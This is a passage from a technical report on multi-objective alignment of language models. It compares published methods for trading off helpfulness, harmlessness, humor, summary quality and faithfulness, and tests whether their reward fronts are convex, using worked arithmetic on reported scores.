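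Zhong and colleagues also trained 11 separate models from Llama 1, one for each weight. Researchers usually treat such a set as the best achievable result, but Panacea's front was both better and smoother. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning about one reward helped Panacea with the other. Because Panacea did better with a single model that had almost the same number of trainable parameters as each of the 11, the separate models had not reached the true front. Any unevenness in their points is therefore better evidence about training than about the front's shape.

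The front's shape also changed during training. Panacea learned harmlessness quickly, then improved on helpfulness. Early fronts contained more dominated points, and the front became broad and convex only at the end. Stopping training sooner would have given a different shape for the same rewards and weights.

### Adding conciseness and other qualities

The version with conciseness used Llama 2 and a simple formula in place of a learned reward model. For a response of *l* tokens,

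$$r_{\text{concise}} = \begin{cases} 4 & \text{if } l \le 50 \\ 5 - l/50 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The conciseness reward is 3 for a 100-token answer and −1 for a 300-token answer. Below 50 tokens, shortening an answer doesn't raise the reward further, so conciseness no longer conflicts with the other two rewards.

Zhong and colleagues evaluated 21 combinations of weights, in steps of 0.2. Panacea's points spread evenly over the front, while most of the interpolated models clustered in one corner. Panacea's hypervolume was 17,097, compared with 13,519 for the interpolated models. With DPO, where the shorter response always counted as more concise, the hypervolumes were much closer, at 0.177 and 0.171. The researchers describe this front as evenly distributed, which refers to its spacing and doesn't establish whether it is convex. Convexity is also hard to judge by eye with three rewards.

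In its largest experiment, Panacea covered ten qualities, including humor, formality and sycophancy, by training Llama 3 8B to imitate example answers written in each style. Over 715 combinations of weights, Panacea's hypervolume was 0.12, against 0.01 for parameter interpolation. Advantages multiply across the ten dimensions, so reaching about 28% further along every axis would be enough to produce this twelvefold difference.

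### Linear weights against the worst dimension

Panacea also provides a direct comparison of linear weights with a method that can reach dents. In the Tchebycheff version, the model maximizes

$$\min_i\; \lambda_i\,(J_i - z_i)$$

where λ<sub>i</sub> is the weight on objective *i* and *z<sub>i</sub>* is a value that the objective cannot exceed. All progress on other objectives counts for nothing until the worst weighted shortfall improves.

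Zhong and colleagues made this comparison only with DPO, where *z<sub>i</sub>* is zero. With reinforcement learning, they would have needed to know the highest possible reward. Their formula for that case also takes each response's worst shortfall before averaging, so it suits a reader who cares about a single response better than it suits a developer who cares about averages.

Each DPO model was scored on how often it ranked the two answers in a labeled pair correctly. A ranking is correct if the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's is higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. Each model gets one accuracy for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

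| Starting model | Training | Hypervolume | Sparsity (lower means smaller gaps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Linear | 0.337 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 | Tchebycheff | 0.334 | 0.53 |
| Llama 1 | Linear | 0.322 | 0.30 |
| Llama 1 | Tchebycheff | 0.317 | 0.95 |

Linear weights give about 1% and 1.6% more hypervolume than Tchebycheff training, which makes a large dent in the front unlikely, at least among the models that Panacea can represent. If the front is roughly a straight line and the reference point is at the corner below it, a gap covering a fraction *g* of the line reduces the hypervolume by a fraction *g*². Linear weights that missed half the front would therefore have lost about a quarter of the hypervolume, and Tchebycheff training should have scored much higher.

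By the same arithmetic, a hole across a tenth of the front lowers hypervolume by only 1%, and by even less with a more distant reference point. The comparison could miss such a hole, because the differences in the table are at least that large. The small lead also doesn't show that linear weights are better. The Tchebycheff points have wider gaps between them, which lowers hypervolume even when the points lie on the same curve, and the table gives one number per method with no spread over seeds.

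Accuracy is also a poor measure for finding dents. A model can match only one of the two labels on a pair when they conflict, so if a share *c* of the pairs conflict and both accuracies use the same pairs, the accuracies can sum to at most 2 − *c*. Perfect models would therefore lie on a straight line from (1, 1 − *c*) to (1 − *c*, 1), with no dent where Tchebycheff training could have an advantage. The real models fell well short of that line, with an average weighted accuracy of about 0.65, so the difficulty of learning the labels probably shaped the measured front more than the conflict between them did.

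### Summary quality against faithfulness

Jiang and colleagues tested *SURF* on summaries of Reddit posts, with one reward model for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the post. They trained small updates to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 4,096 prompts with β at 0.05. They first trained a shared model with equal weights on the two rewards for ten passes over the data, then trained each model from that starting point for 12 more passes.

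*SURF* compares six evenly spaced weights with six that it adapts during training to even out the distances between neighboring points. Both sets are linear weights, so the comparison is about which linear weights to use.

| Measure | Evenly spaced weights | Adapted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, net of the KL penalty | 3.76 ± 0.31 | 4.03 ± 0.35 |
| Hypervolume, rewards alone | 4.00 ± 0.30 | 4.24 ± 0.35 |
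| Variation in gap length, net of the penalty | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.30 ± 0.17 |
| Longest gap divided by shortest, net of the penalty | 5.89 ± 1.15 | 2.93 ± 5.35 |

The ranges show the spread over ten evaluation batches of 64 prompts, not over repeated training. Variation in gap length is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean.

The adapted weights raise the net hypervolume by 7%, but more even spacing alone could explain the gain, even if the middle models are no better at combining quality with faithfulness. The two sets share the same end models and differ only in the four between them. For six points on a straight front with a gap variation of *V*, the hypervolume measured from the corner is ½(1 − (1 + *V*²)/5). This rises from 0.358 to 0.391, or 9%, when *V* falls from 0.65 to 0.30.

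The gaps also limit how wide a dent could be. With five gaps and a variation of 0.30, no gap can take up more than 32% of the front's length. A wider dent would have left a longer gap that no linear weights could fill. This limit holds only if the models were fully trained. Because every model started from the one trained with equal weights, a partly trained model could be in the middle of the front even if further training would move it to one end. Jiang and colleagues did not test convexity on the language models.

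Leaving out the KL penalty made little difference here. The gap variation stayed at 0.65 for evenly spaced weights and fell from 0.30 to 0.29 for adapted ones. If both hypervolumes use the same reference point, the penalty lowered each reward by no more than roughly 0.06 for a typical model. In the Gaussian example, by contrast, the penalty accounted for all of the outward bulge.

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the same two reward models with the much larger Llama 2 7B. Their results show how the starting point can limit a front. The original model wrote faithful summaries, but the quality reward model gave them low scores. Training on human-preferred summaries improved quality but reduced faithfulness. When the researchers then applied reinforcement learning with five different weights, the lost faithfulness was hard to recover.

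Their own method trains the original model without reinforcement learning. It adds each training response's reward scores to the prompt, so the model learns what responses with those scores look like. When the model is used, the prompt contains the scores the user wants. With two rewards, the requested score is the highest possible for any reward with a preference of at least 0.5. For a smaller preference *w*, it is 2*w* of the way up that reward's range. A user with equal preferences therefore asks for the maximum on both rewards, which may be impossible.

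These preferences aren't weights in a sum, so the resulting models don't have to be supported points, and this method could in principle produce models inside a dent. Yang and colleagues tested it on 2,000 prompts for each of two tasks. Its front was further out than that of the reinforcement-learning models on all four reward pairs: helpfulness against harmlessness, helpfulness against humor, and faithfulness against each of two measures of summary quality. On the assistant task, it took 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for reinforcement learning. The better front doesn't show that there is a dent, because the reinforcement-learning models probably hadn't reached their own front. Five weights are also too few to distinguish a hole from a stretch where the models change quickly.

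### Training on comparisons and selected responses

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended DPO to several rewards and trained one model per weight. Their method, MODPO, learns one quality from labeled pairs and takes the other from a reward model *r*<sub>1</sub>. With weight *w* on the labeled quality, the loss for a preferred response *y*<sup>+</sup> and a rejected response *y*<sup>−</sup> is

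$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w}\Big[\beta\Delta - (1-w)\big(r_1(x,y^+) - r_1(x,y^-)\big)\Big]\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function and Δ measures how much more tuning has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. If the preferred response scores badly on *r*<sub>1</sub>, the bracket is already larger, so the loss pushes the model toward that response less strongly. At the optimum, βΔ equals the weighted difference between the two responses over both rewards. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same optimum.

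Any difference between the two methods' fronts must therefore come from training or from errors in the learned rewards. On 10,000 BeaverTails examples, Zhou and colleagues found MODPO's fronts at least as good as those from reinforcement learning, at several values of β and with about a third of the computation. They also paired human preference with relevance, factuality and completeness in long answers to questions. Yang and colleagues later found that MODPO could balance helpfulness and harmlessness but failed to improve both rewards on Reddit summaries. A dent in the front probably doesn't explain this failure, because it would stop exact reinforcement learning at the same weights too.

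In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) put the weights in the prompt of a single model. The model writes two responses, reward models score them, and the response with the higher weighted sum becomes the preferred one. If the weights sum to 1 and the first response is better by 0.3 on helpfulness but worse by 0.1 on harmlessness, it is preferred whenever the weight on helpfulness is above 0.25. If it were better on both, it would be preferred whatever the weights, so the model learns to follow the weights only from pairs that the rewards rank differently.

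They trained two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google language model, with β at 0.01 and rewards scaled roughly to between 0 and 1, and evaluated each at 11 weights. The rewards were either helpfulness and harmlessness, on a dataset from Anthropic, or summary quality and entailment, meaning whether the post supports the summary. The fronts lay outside those of most competing methods. The exception was interpolation between models specialized by online DPO, which scored higher on each single reward but balanced the two less well.

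The shape of the front changed with how often each weight appeared in training, even though the rewards and starting models stayed the same. When extreme weights were common, the assistant model collapsed into two modes, giving either helpful answers or harmless ones, with nothing in between. On a chart, this collapse would look exactly like a severe dent in the front, but a different choice of training weights removed it. When balanced weights were common, the summarization model produced much the same trade-off whatever weights the prompt contained. The summarization front was also narrow after one pass over the data and widened with more training.

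In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on helpfulness and verbosity. They express a preference as a unit vector of weights, which can be negative. For example, (0.8, −0.6) rewards helpfulness and penalizes length. In each of several rounds, they generate several responses for a random prompt and preference, then train the model on the response with the highest weighted sum of rewards. They justify linear weights by asserting that trying all combinations can "sufficiently cover a significant area of the Pareto front".

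This kind of selection can produce a differently shaped front from a fixed KL penalty, even with the same model and rewards. If no two of *n* responses tie, choosing the best one in the first round moves the response distribution a KL distance of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* from where it started, whatever the direction. With Gaussian rewards, the average scores would then trace an ellipse, whereas a fixed KL penalty would give a straight line.

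*COS-DPO*, by Ren, Xiao and colleagues, and *One Model for All* also train one model for many preferences. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* replaces weights with thresholds, maximizing one objective while keeping the others above chosen minimum levels. This can also select compromises inside a dent in the front.

### How the reward pairs compare

| Work | Rewards | How the researchers judged the front |
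|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness, with and without conciseness | Called the two-reward front convex by eye, over three seeds |
| Jiang and colleagues | Summary quality and faithfulness | Assumed convexity and measured spacing |
| Yang and colleagues | Harmlessness or humor against helpfulness; summary quality against faithfulness | Compared which curve lay further out |
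| Gupta and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness; summary quality and entailment | Compared which curve lay further out |
| Zhou and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness; human preference against relevance, factuality or completeness | Compared which front dominated |

The evidence for an outward-curving front is strongest for helpfulness against harmlessness. Differences between prompts probably explain much of the curve, because a model can start by giving safe answers where they reduce helpfulness least. Suppose that a safe answer raises harmlessness by 1 on every prompt, but lowers helpfulness by 0.1 on half the prompts and by 1 on the other half. With helpfulness listed first, a model that answers every prompt as helpfully as possible scores (1, 0) on average, and one that answers every prompt safely scores (0.45, 1). A model that answers safely only on the first half of the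 prompts scores (0.95, 0.5), which is much more helpful than the midpoint between the other two, (0.725, 0.5), and equally harmless.

The two rewards can conflict less than their names suggest. Gupta and colleagues describe them as anti-correlated on Anthropic's data. On BeaverTails, however, Zhong and colleagues found that Panacea improved both rewards over the starting model at every preference they plotted, so the trade-off was in how much each reward improved. Some of this improvement may come from the parameters that Panacea uses for all preferences.

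Summary quality and faithfulness conflict more clearly, since training on preferred summaries raised one and lowered the other. Gupta and colleagues give a likely reason for the conflict in their similar pair, which is that the entailment reward favors short summaries while the quality reward favors comprehensive ones. The spacing figures from Jiang and colleagues don't show whether the front between quality and faithfulness is curved or nearly straight. The clearest case for a straight front is the DPO accuracy measure, where the labels impose a straight limit.

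Pairs that combine human preference with factuality, relevance or completeness should conflict least, because people usually prefer answers with these qualities. The shape of the front matters less for such pairs because a small difference between its ends limits the hull gap. If the ends differ by *a* on one reward and *b* on the other, no point between them can have a hull gap above *ab*/(*a* + *b*). If they differ by 0.1 on each reward, the hull gap is at most 0.05.

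## Fronts measured by blending specialized models

Training a separate model for every set of reward weights takes a lot of compute. Researchers can instead train one specialized model per reward, which gives the ends of the front, and blend these models to get the points in between. Each extra point then requires only an evaluation, so they can plot enough points to draw a smooth curve.

The curve shows what the blending rule produces, which may be worse than the trade-off front. Every point on the curve is attainable, so the front must be at least as high wherever the curve rises above the straight line between its endpoints. Where the curve falls below that line, the front may still lie above it, because nobody trained the blended models for those compromises.

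In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tuned two T5-Large models, one for relevance and one for factuality. At first, averaging the models' parameters and blending their predictions gave similar curves. The researchers then reversed the signs of two sets of matrices in the last two layers of one model. The model multiplies the outputs of these matrices together, so the signs cancel, and neither its behavior nor the attainable set changes. But the curve from averaging parameters fell noticeably behind the curve from blending predictions.

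### How the two methods work

Parameter interpolation starts with copies of one reference model. Developers tune each copy on a different reward, then average the resulting parameters. With two specialized models, the blend is

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2$$

Scoring each blended model's responses as λ moves from 0 to 1 traces the curve. λ measures distance along a straight line through the parameters, not the weight on a reward, so the model at λ = 0.3 doesn't necessarily maximize any weighted sum of the rewards.

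Prediction blending keeps all the specialized models running. At each step, it multiplies their next-token probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight:

$$\pi_w(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i}$$

Blending multiplies the models' probabilities because the reward appears in an exponent in the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Multiplying powers of these probabilities adds the weighted rewards in the exponent. With perfect specialized models, blending the probabilities of whole responses would therefore give the best policy for each weighted sum and recover the front for rewards net of the penalty, with no further training.

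Blending one token at a time only approximates blending whole responses. Suppose that two models each start a response with A half the time and with B half the time. After B they agree on the rest, but after A each writes its own ending 99% of the time and the other's 1% of the time. An equal blend of whole responses starts with B 83% of the time, because it gives less weight to openings after which the models disagree. A token-by-token blend still starts with B only half the time.

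Shi and colleagues also choose the highest-scoring token at every step, so the output isn't random. They note that this makes it impossible to directly measure the KL divergence from the reference model. Their charts therefore show only rewards.

Parameter interpolation adds a further approximation. If the specialized models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters is equivalent to blending their predictions. Otherwise, the two are close only if tuning has changed the parameters slightly. Rame and colleagues give this closeness as the reason interpolation works. In their image-captioning test, averaging predictions performed better than averaging parameters but took twice the computation to run.

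### Rewarded soups

Rame and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, tuned to follow instructions, and trained small updates with reinforcement learning. The tasks were news summaries, Reddit summaries, Stack Exchange answers, movie reviews and general assistance. Each experiment used two reward models, except one assistant experiment that used four. For summaries, one reward model emphasized completeness and the other factuality. The reward models for the other tasks all scored whether an answer was adequate and differed in design and training, so they probably conflicted less than the summary rewards.

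The paper's first working hypothesis is that, for all mixing proportions and every reward *k*,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

In all five two-reward tasks, the interpolated curve lay above the line between its endpoints, which satisfies the strict form of the chord test described earlier.

The second hypothesis is that the interpolated models include the whole front. Rame and colleagues compared them with models trained on weighted rewards, and interpolation did about as well as retraining. By the areas reported earlier, it did 8% worse on news summaries and 1% better on Reddit summaries. On the other tasks they trained only one model for comparison, on the average of the two rewards, and they report that the interpolated curve passed through its point.

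One of their image-generation experiments shows that even specialized models can be undertrained. They tuned a model on each of two aesthetic rewards, then moved the first model's parameters 10% or 20% of the way toward the second's. Both rewards rose, including the one the first model was tuned on, so that model hadn't reached its own optimum. When the specialized models at the ends of a front are undertrained, the line between them is lower, which makes the chord test easier to pass.

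### A smooth curve inside the front

Rame and colleagues prove that interpolation is close to optimal when the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters and curve along the same axes. It can still fall short of the front in this case, as an example from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, shows. Their model has two parameters, *x* and *y*, and the rewards are

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

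The last four rows of the table follow from these formulas.

| Model | Parameters | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized in the first reward | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 |
| Specialized in the second reward | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 |
| Coin toss between the two | none | −4 | −10 |
| Equal interpolation | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 |
| Trained with weight 0.7 on the first reward | (1.6, −0.26) | −1.96 | −4.13 |
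| Trained with equal weights | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 |

The interpolated model easily beats the coin toss. The first hypothesis holds for every proportion here because both rewards are concave functions of the parameters. The interpolated curve also never bends inward. But the model trained with weight 0.7 beats the interpolated one on both rewards. The second reward is four times as sensitive to *y* as the first, so the best compromises set *y* closer to the value that maximizes the second reward, whereas interpolation averages both parameters in the same proportion.

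Bone Soup, the method Xie and colleagues propose, trains each model on a mixture of the rewards and then averages the models. In the example, one model is trained with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two rewards, and the other with the weights reversed. Averaging these two models gives (2, −0.58), almost exactly the optimum for equal weights. For a user who wants only the first reward, the method extrapolates, taking three times the first model's parameters minus twice the second's.

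Xie and colleagues then tested the method on Llama 2 7B. The table gives hypervolumes.

| Rewards | Parameter interpolation | Prediction blending | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humor | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and summary preference | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

Bone Soup's lead suggests that the other two curves lay well inside the front. Part of the lead may come from a final step that moves the merged model up to 50% further from the reference model. This can raise rewards but also increases the KL penalty, which these hypervolumes appear to leave out. On summaries, Rewards-in-Context, the method that puts requested scores in the prompt, reached an even higher hypervolume of 1.23, in a different region of the chart.

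### Multi-objective decoding

Shi and colleagues called their version of prediction blending "multi-objective decoding" and tested it mainly on Llama 2 7B. They trained specialized models with reinforcement learning and evaluated each pair at 11 weights on 2,000 prompts. For summary quality and faithfulness, the blended curve generally lay outside both the interpolated curve and the curve from models trained on weighted rewards.

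For the assistant task, Shi and colleagues specialized models in helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. Blending the models' predictions clearly beat interpolating their parameters on all three pairs of rewards, by a larger margin than Xie and colleagues found, but it did worse than retraining on harmlessness against humor. Shi and colleagues also blended models tuned with DPO on BeaverTails. The results were generally better than interpolation and slightly worse than MODPO, which trains a separate model for each weighting of the rewards.

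Blending even perfect specialized models can at best match exact retraining on net rewards. Blending's lead on summaries must therefore come from incomplete retraining or from differences that a chart of rewards alone doesn't show, such as KL distance.

Its shortfall on harmlessness and humor may be because retraining can find responses that are both harmless and funny, even if neither specialized model is likely to produce them. Shi and colleagues give an extreme example without a KL penalty. Two responses score (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and each specialized model always gives a different one of these. Two other responses score (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0). The specialized models never produce either, so no way of blending them can identify the better one.

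A KL penalty solves this problem in theory, because each specialized model then gives the (0.5, 0.5) response more probability than the (0, 0) response. In practice, training may rarely sample such responses. Shi and colleagues bound the loss from imperfect specialized models, but the bound grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the reference model and the specialized models.

### Why averaging parameters can miss the best policy

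Shi and colleagues also prove that the best policy for a weighted sum can lie off the interpolation path. Their counterexample is a small two-layer network that chooses among three responses. Each response scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other two. The reference model picks each response with equal probability, and β is 1.

Each specialized model gives its preferred response a logit (a score that the model converts into a probability) of 1 and the others 0. Averaging the parameters in proportions λ<sub>1</sub>, λ<sub>2</sub> and λ<sub>3</sub> applies the proportions in both layers, so the logits become λ<sub>1</sub>², λ<sub>2</sub>² and λ<sub>3</sub>². For reward weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy has logits that rise in steps of 1/3. The proportions would have to sum to at least 1.39 to produce those logits, but they must sum to 1.

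If we drop the third reward but keep the third response, the counterexample becomes a chord test. The table gives the scores on the two remaining rewards.

| Equal proportions | Reward alone | Net of the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter interpolation | 0.360 | 0.353 |
| Prediction blending | 0.384 | 0.359 |
| Halfway between the specialized models | 0.394 | 0.271 |

Both blended models fail the chord test on rewards alone, although prediction blending gives exactly the best policy for equal weights. It falls 0.010 short because the test leaves out the penalty. Interpolation falls a further 0.024 behind because it scales the logits by a quarter instead of a half. With the penalty included, interpolation scores only 0.006 below the best policy, so its loss can be small even though the theorem rules out a general guarantee.

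A similar shrinkage can affect the small updates that many researchers train. Each update is a product of two matrices, and averaging the matrices separately gives a different result from averaging the products.

### Extrapolating past the ends

If tuning moves a model in a useful direction, moving it further may raise the rewards more. Liu (2025), in *PEO*, trains one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness with DPO and interpolates between them. PEO then adds further multiples of each model's change from the reference model:

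$$\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \sum_i (\lambda_i + \varphi_i)(\theta_i - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The λ<sub>i</sub> are the interpolation proportions and the φ<sub>i</sub> are the extra multiples, which Liu chooses by search. If tuning has changed the model only slightly, scaling up its changes has about the same effect as lowering β. The higher rewards therefore come with a greater KL distance.

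Liu concludes that interpolation gives flexible trade-offs "but no further optimization", since moving toward one specialized model sacrifices the other's strength. The paper covers four starting models and five test sets. In 15 of the 20 combinations, its results imply that sending each prompt at random to one of the two specialized models would beat the interpolated model on both rewards. Many of the margins are small, and the results have no error bars.

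The largest gap is for Llama 1 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The models scored as follows, where a higher harmlessness score is better.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized in helpfulness | 6.31 | 7.86 |
| Specialized in harmlessness | 3.93 | 12.43 |
| Interpolated | 4.11 | 9.55 |
| Trained on both qualities together | 5.49 | 9.32 |
| PEO | 13.59 | 12.67 |

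Sending 56% of prompts to the harmlessness model and the rest to the helpfulness model would give average rewards of about (4.98, 10.42), which is 0.87 higher than the interpolated model on each reward. The jointly trained model has a hull gap of only 0.04 against the same two endpoints. The interpolated model's large shortfall therefore comes from interpolation and is weak evidence about the shape of the front. PEO's scores also show that the specialized models were far from the highest rewards attainable without a tight KL limit.

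Extrapolation can also break a model. Shi and colleagues gave harmlessness a negative weight to make a model deliberately harmful. Prediction blending produced fluent harmful text even with weights of 5 and −4, while parameter interpolation failed to produce meaningful responses once the negative weight reached −2. Bone Soup can use multipliers of 3 and −2 in part because its two models were trained on similar reward mixtures and so should be closer together.

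### Training models for blending

Another solution is to include the blended models in training. Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which Wang, Kidambi and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the reward weights as an input. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that feeds the weights into the model's attention layers. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) reports that CLP can also take the weights through the prompt, and that it uses the same weights to combine the rewards during training. The intermediate models are therefore trained on the reward combinations they will be used for.

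Karouzos and Aletras's LambdaMix can be compared closely with ordinary interpolation because it also mixes parameters linearly. It adds one small update, or adapter, per reward to a frozen base model, and the user's weights set how much of each adapter to include. During training, the method picks weights, generates responses with that mixture, and updates the adapters using the same weights on the rewards. It starts with equal weights and gradually widens the range. Because it rescales each reward within every group of responses, it doesn't maximize a fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards.

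Karouzos and Aletras tested four base models on two pairs of objectives. One pair was helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other was solving math problems correctly and following instructions about the response. LambdaMix had a higher hypervolume than every method of merging separately trained models in all eight combinations of model and objective pair. A straight path through the parameters can therefore give good compromises if training shapes the whole path.

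On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix with equal weights scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness. It beat all ten separately trained models on both rewards, including those trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness, so separate training did not reach the front even at its ends.

Routing can perform as well as training the blends. Karouzos and Aletras tested a version of hierarchical mixture of experts that chooses among two adapters and their merged model. It had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix on Olmo 3 7B for helpfulness and harmlessness. Other methods steer a model while it generates text. For example, PRISM combines predictions from jointly trained branches, and PARM guides a frozen model with a reward model that takes the user's preferences as input.

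### When interpolation between the ends works

Interpolation did badly in the summarization test by Jiang and colleagues, with a hypervolume of 0.75, compared with 3.76 for models trained at evenly spaced weights. Judging from the reported variation in gap length, a single gap between neighboring interpolated models, which differed by 0.2 in mixing proportion, took up about 87% of the curve's length. Leaving out the KL penalty raised the hypervolume only to 0.95, so the penalty doesn't explain the failure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's small size (half a billion parameters) and limited training may have contributed.

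Rame and colleagues used a model 14 times larger on the same kind of summaries and found that interpolation matched retraining. The two experiments also used different reward models and training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

How much the specialized models' parameters differ may matter more. In the Panacea experiments, interpolation fell far behind after reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty, but only slightly behind after DPO with three rewards. This fits the theory that averaging parameters works best when tuning has changed them little. But interpolation mostly failed the chord test in Liu's experiments, which also used DPO, so the training method alone doesn't determine how well interpolation works.

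Interpolated models can be evenly spaced and still lie off the front. Jiang and colleagues found this in a simple game that trades treasure against travel time, where the interpolated policies were almost perfectly spaced. The interpolated policies still had a higher hypervolume than policies trained at evenly spaced weights, which clustered together. A researcher who finds a sag in an interpolated curve can check it by training a model for a compromise in the middle. If that model lands clearly outside the curve at a similar KL distance, interpolation caused at least part of the sag.

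## A convexity test on published helpfulness, harmlessness and humor scores

Most papers publish their fronts only as charts, which are too coarse to show a hull gap of a few hundredths. Shi and colleagues also publish the scores for one experiment with three rewards. Their table covers the three specialized assistant models from the previous section and 20 blends of them, ten made by prediction blending and ten by parameter interpolation. Each score is an average over 2,000 test prompts. The calculations below are original to this report and use those scores.

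| Model specialized in | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 |
| Harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| Humor | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 |

Helpfulness conflicts with both harmlessness and humor, which conflict much less with each other. The model tuned only for harmlessness scores 0.61 on humor, and the one tuned only for humor scores 0.45 on harmlessness. The humor score comes from a classifier that doesn't seem to require jokes. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which uses the same classifier, notes that it rewards brief, casual replies over long explanations. When a user asked what two-factor authentication is, the humor model of Shi and colleagues only asked what the user meant by it, a reply too short to leave much room for harm.

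### The plane through the specialized models

With three rewards, the chord test compares each blend with the plane through the three specialized models. To find the plane, we look for weights *a*, *b* and *c* that sum to one and give all three models the same weighted score:

$$1.91a - 1.15b - 0.44c \;=\; -0.83a + 1.62b + 0.61c \;=\; -0.11a + 0.45b + 1.64c$$

The weights are about 0.460 for helpfulness, 0.403 for harmlessness and 0.137 for humor, and they give each of the three specialized models a score of 0.355. Any random mixture of those models therefore also scores 0.355. A blend that scores higher is above the plane, so no mixture of the specialized models can beat it on all three rewards. The table lists each blend's helpfulness, harmlessness and humor scores, then its height, which is its weighted score minus 0.355.

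| Weights used for the blend | Prediction blending | Height | Parameter interpolation | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | (−0.09, 0.48, 1.55) | 0.009 | (0.00, 0.41, 1.43) | 0.006 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | (−0.65, 1.42, 0.74) | 0.020 | (−0.55, 1.31, 0.64) | 0.008 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | (0.01, 0.48, 1.30) | 0.021 | (0.21, 0.32, 1.01) | 0.009 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | (−0.19, 0.85, 0.87) | 0.019 | (0.09, 0.58, 0.66) | 0.011 |
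| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | (−0.40, 1.16, 0.67) | 0.020 | (−0.11, 0.86, 0.56) | 0.018 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0.15, 0.50, 0.67) | 0.007 | (0.49, 0.22, 0.46) | 0.022 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | (0.23, 0.48, 0.32) | −0.012 | (0.56, 0.21, 0.29) | 0.027 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | (0.49, 0.10, 0.91) | 0.035 | (0.79, −0.11, 0.57) | 0.042 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | (0.99, −0.26, 0.36) | 0.045 | (1.34, −0.55, 0.05) | 0.047 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | (1.60, −0.84, −0.04) | 0.037 | (1.73, −0.92, −0.23) | 0.039 |

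Nineteen of the 20 blends are above the plane, but by at most 0.047, while each reward varies by more than 2 points across the specialized models. The published scores are rounded to two decimals, which could change a height by up to 0.01, and five of the 19 heights are smaller than that. Sampling noise adds further uncertainty.

The heights above the plane don't show a clear winner between prediction blending and interpolation, although Shi and colleagues conclude that prediction blending is generally better on these three rewards. Prediction blending is higher in the five settings where helpfulness has a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, and interpolation is higher in the other five. On average, prediction blending is 0.020 above the plane and interpolation is 0.023 above it. The two methods' hypervolumes were also close when Xie and colleagues compared them on pairs of these rewards.

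### The blend below the plane

The exception is the prediction blend for weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which scores (0.23, 0.48, 0.32). Sending 36% of prompts to the helpfulness model, 53% to the harmlessness model and 11% to the humor model would give average scores of about (0.24, 0.49, 0.35), which are better on all three rewards. The best mixture of the specialized models beats the blend by 0.012 on each reward.

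The hull gap is larger because it allows mixtures of every other measured model, including the blends. The best mixture uses three models:

- 49% of prompts go to the interpolated model for weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.
- 33% go to the harmlessness model.
- 18% go to the prediction blend for weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

It scores about (0.27, 0.52, 0.36), so the hull gap is 0.038.

A blend can be above the plane and still have a hull gap. The equal-weight prediction blend, which scores (0.15, 0.50, 0.67), is 0.007 above the plane. A developer could beat it on all three scores by sending 45% of prompts to the prediction blend with weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), 41% to the one with weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and 14% to the humor model. This mixture scores about (0.16, 0.53, 0.70).

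These gaps are evidence about the blending rule, since the true front could be well above both the blends and the mixtures.

### Why a specialized model wins at every weight setting

Shi and colleagues also score each blend using the weights that produced it. They highlight the equal-weight result, where prediction blending scores 0.44, 12.8% higher than interpolation's 0.39. But the humor model scores 0.66 under the same weights. In all ten settings, at least one specialized model beats both blends.

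| Weights | Best specialized model | Its weighted score | Prediction blending | Parameter interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
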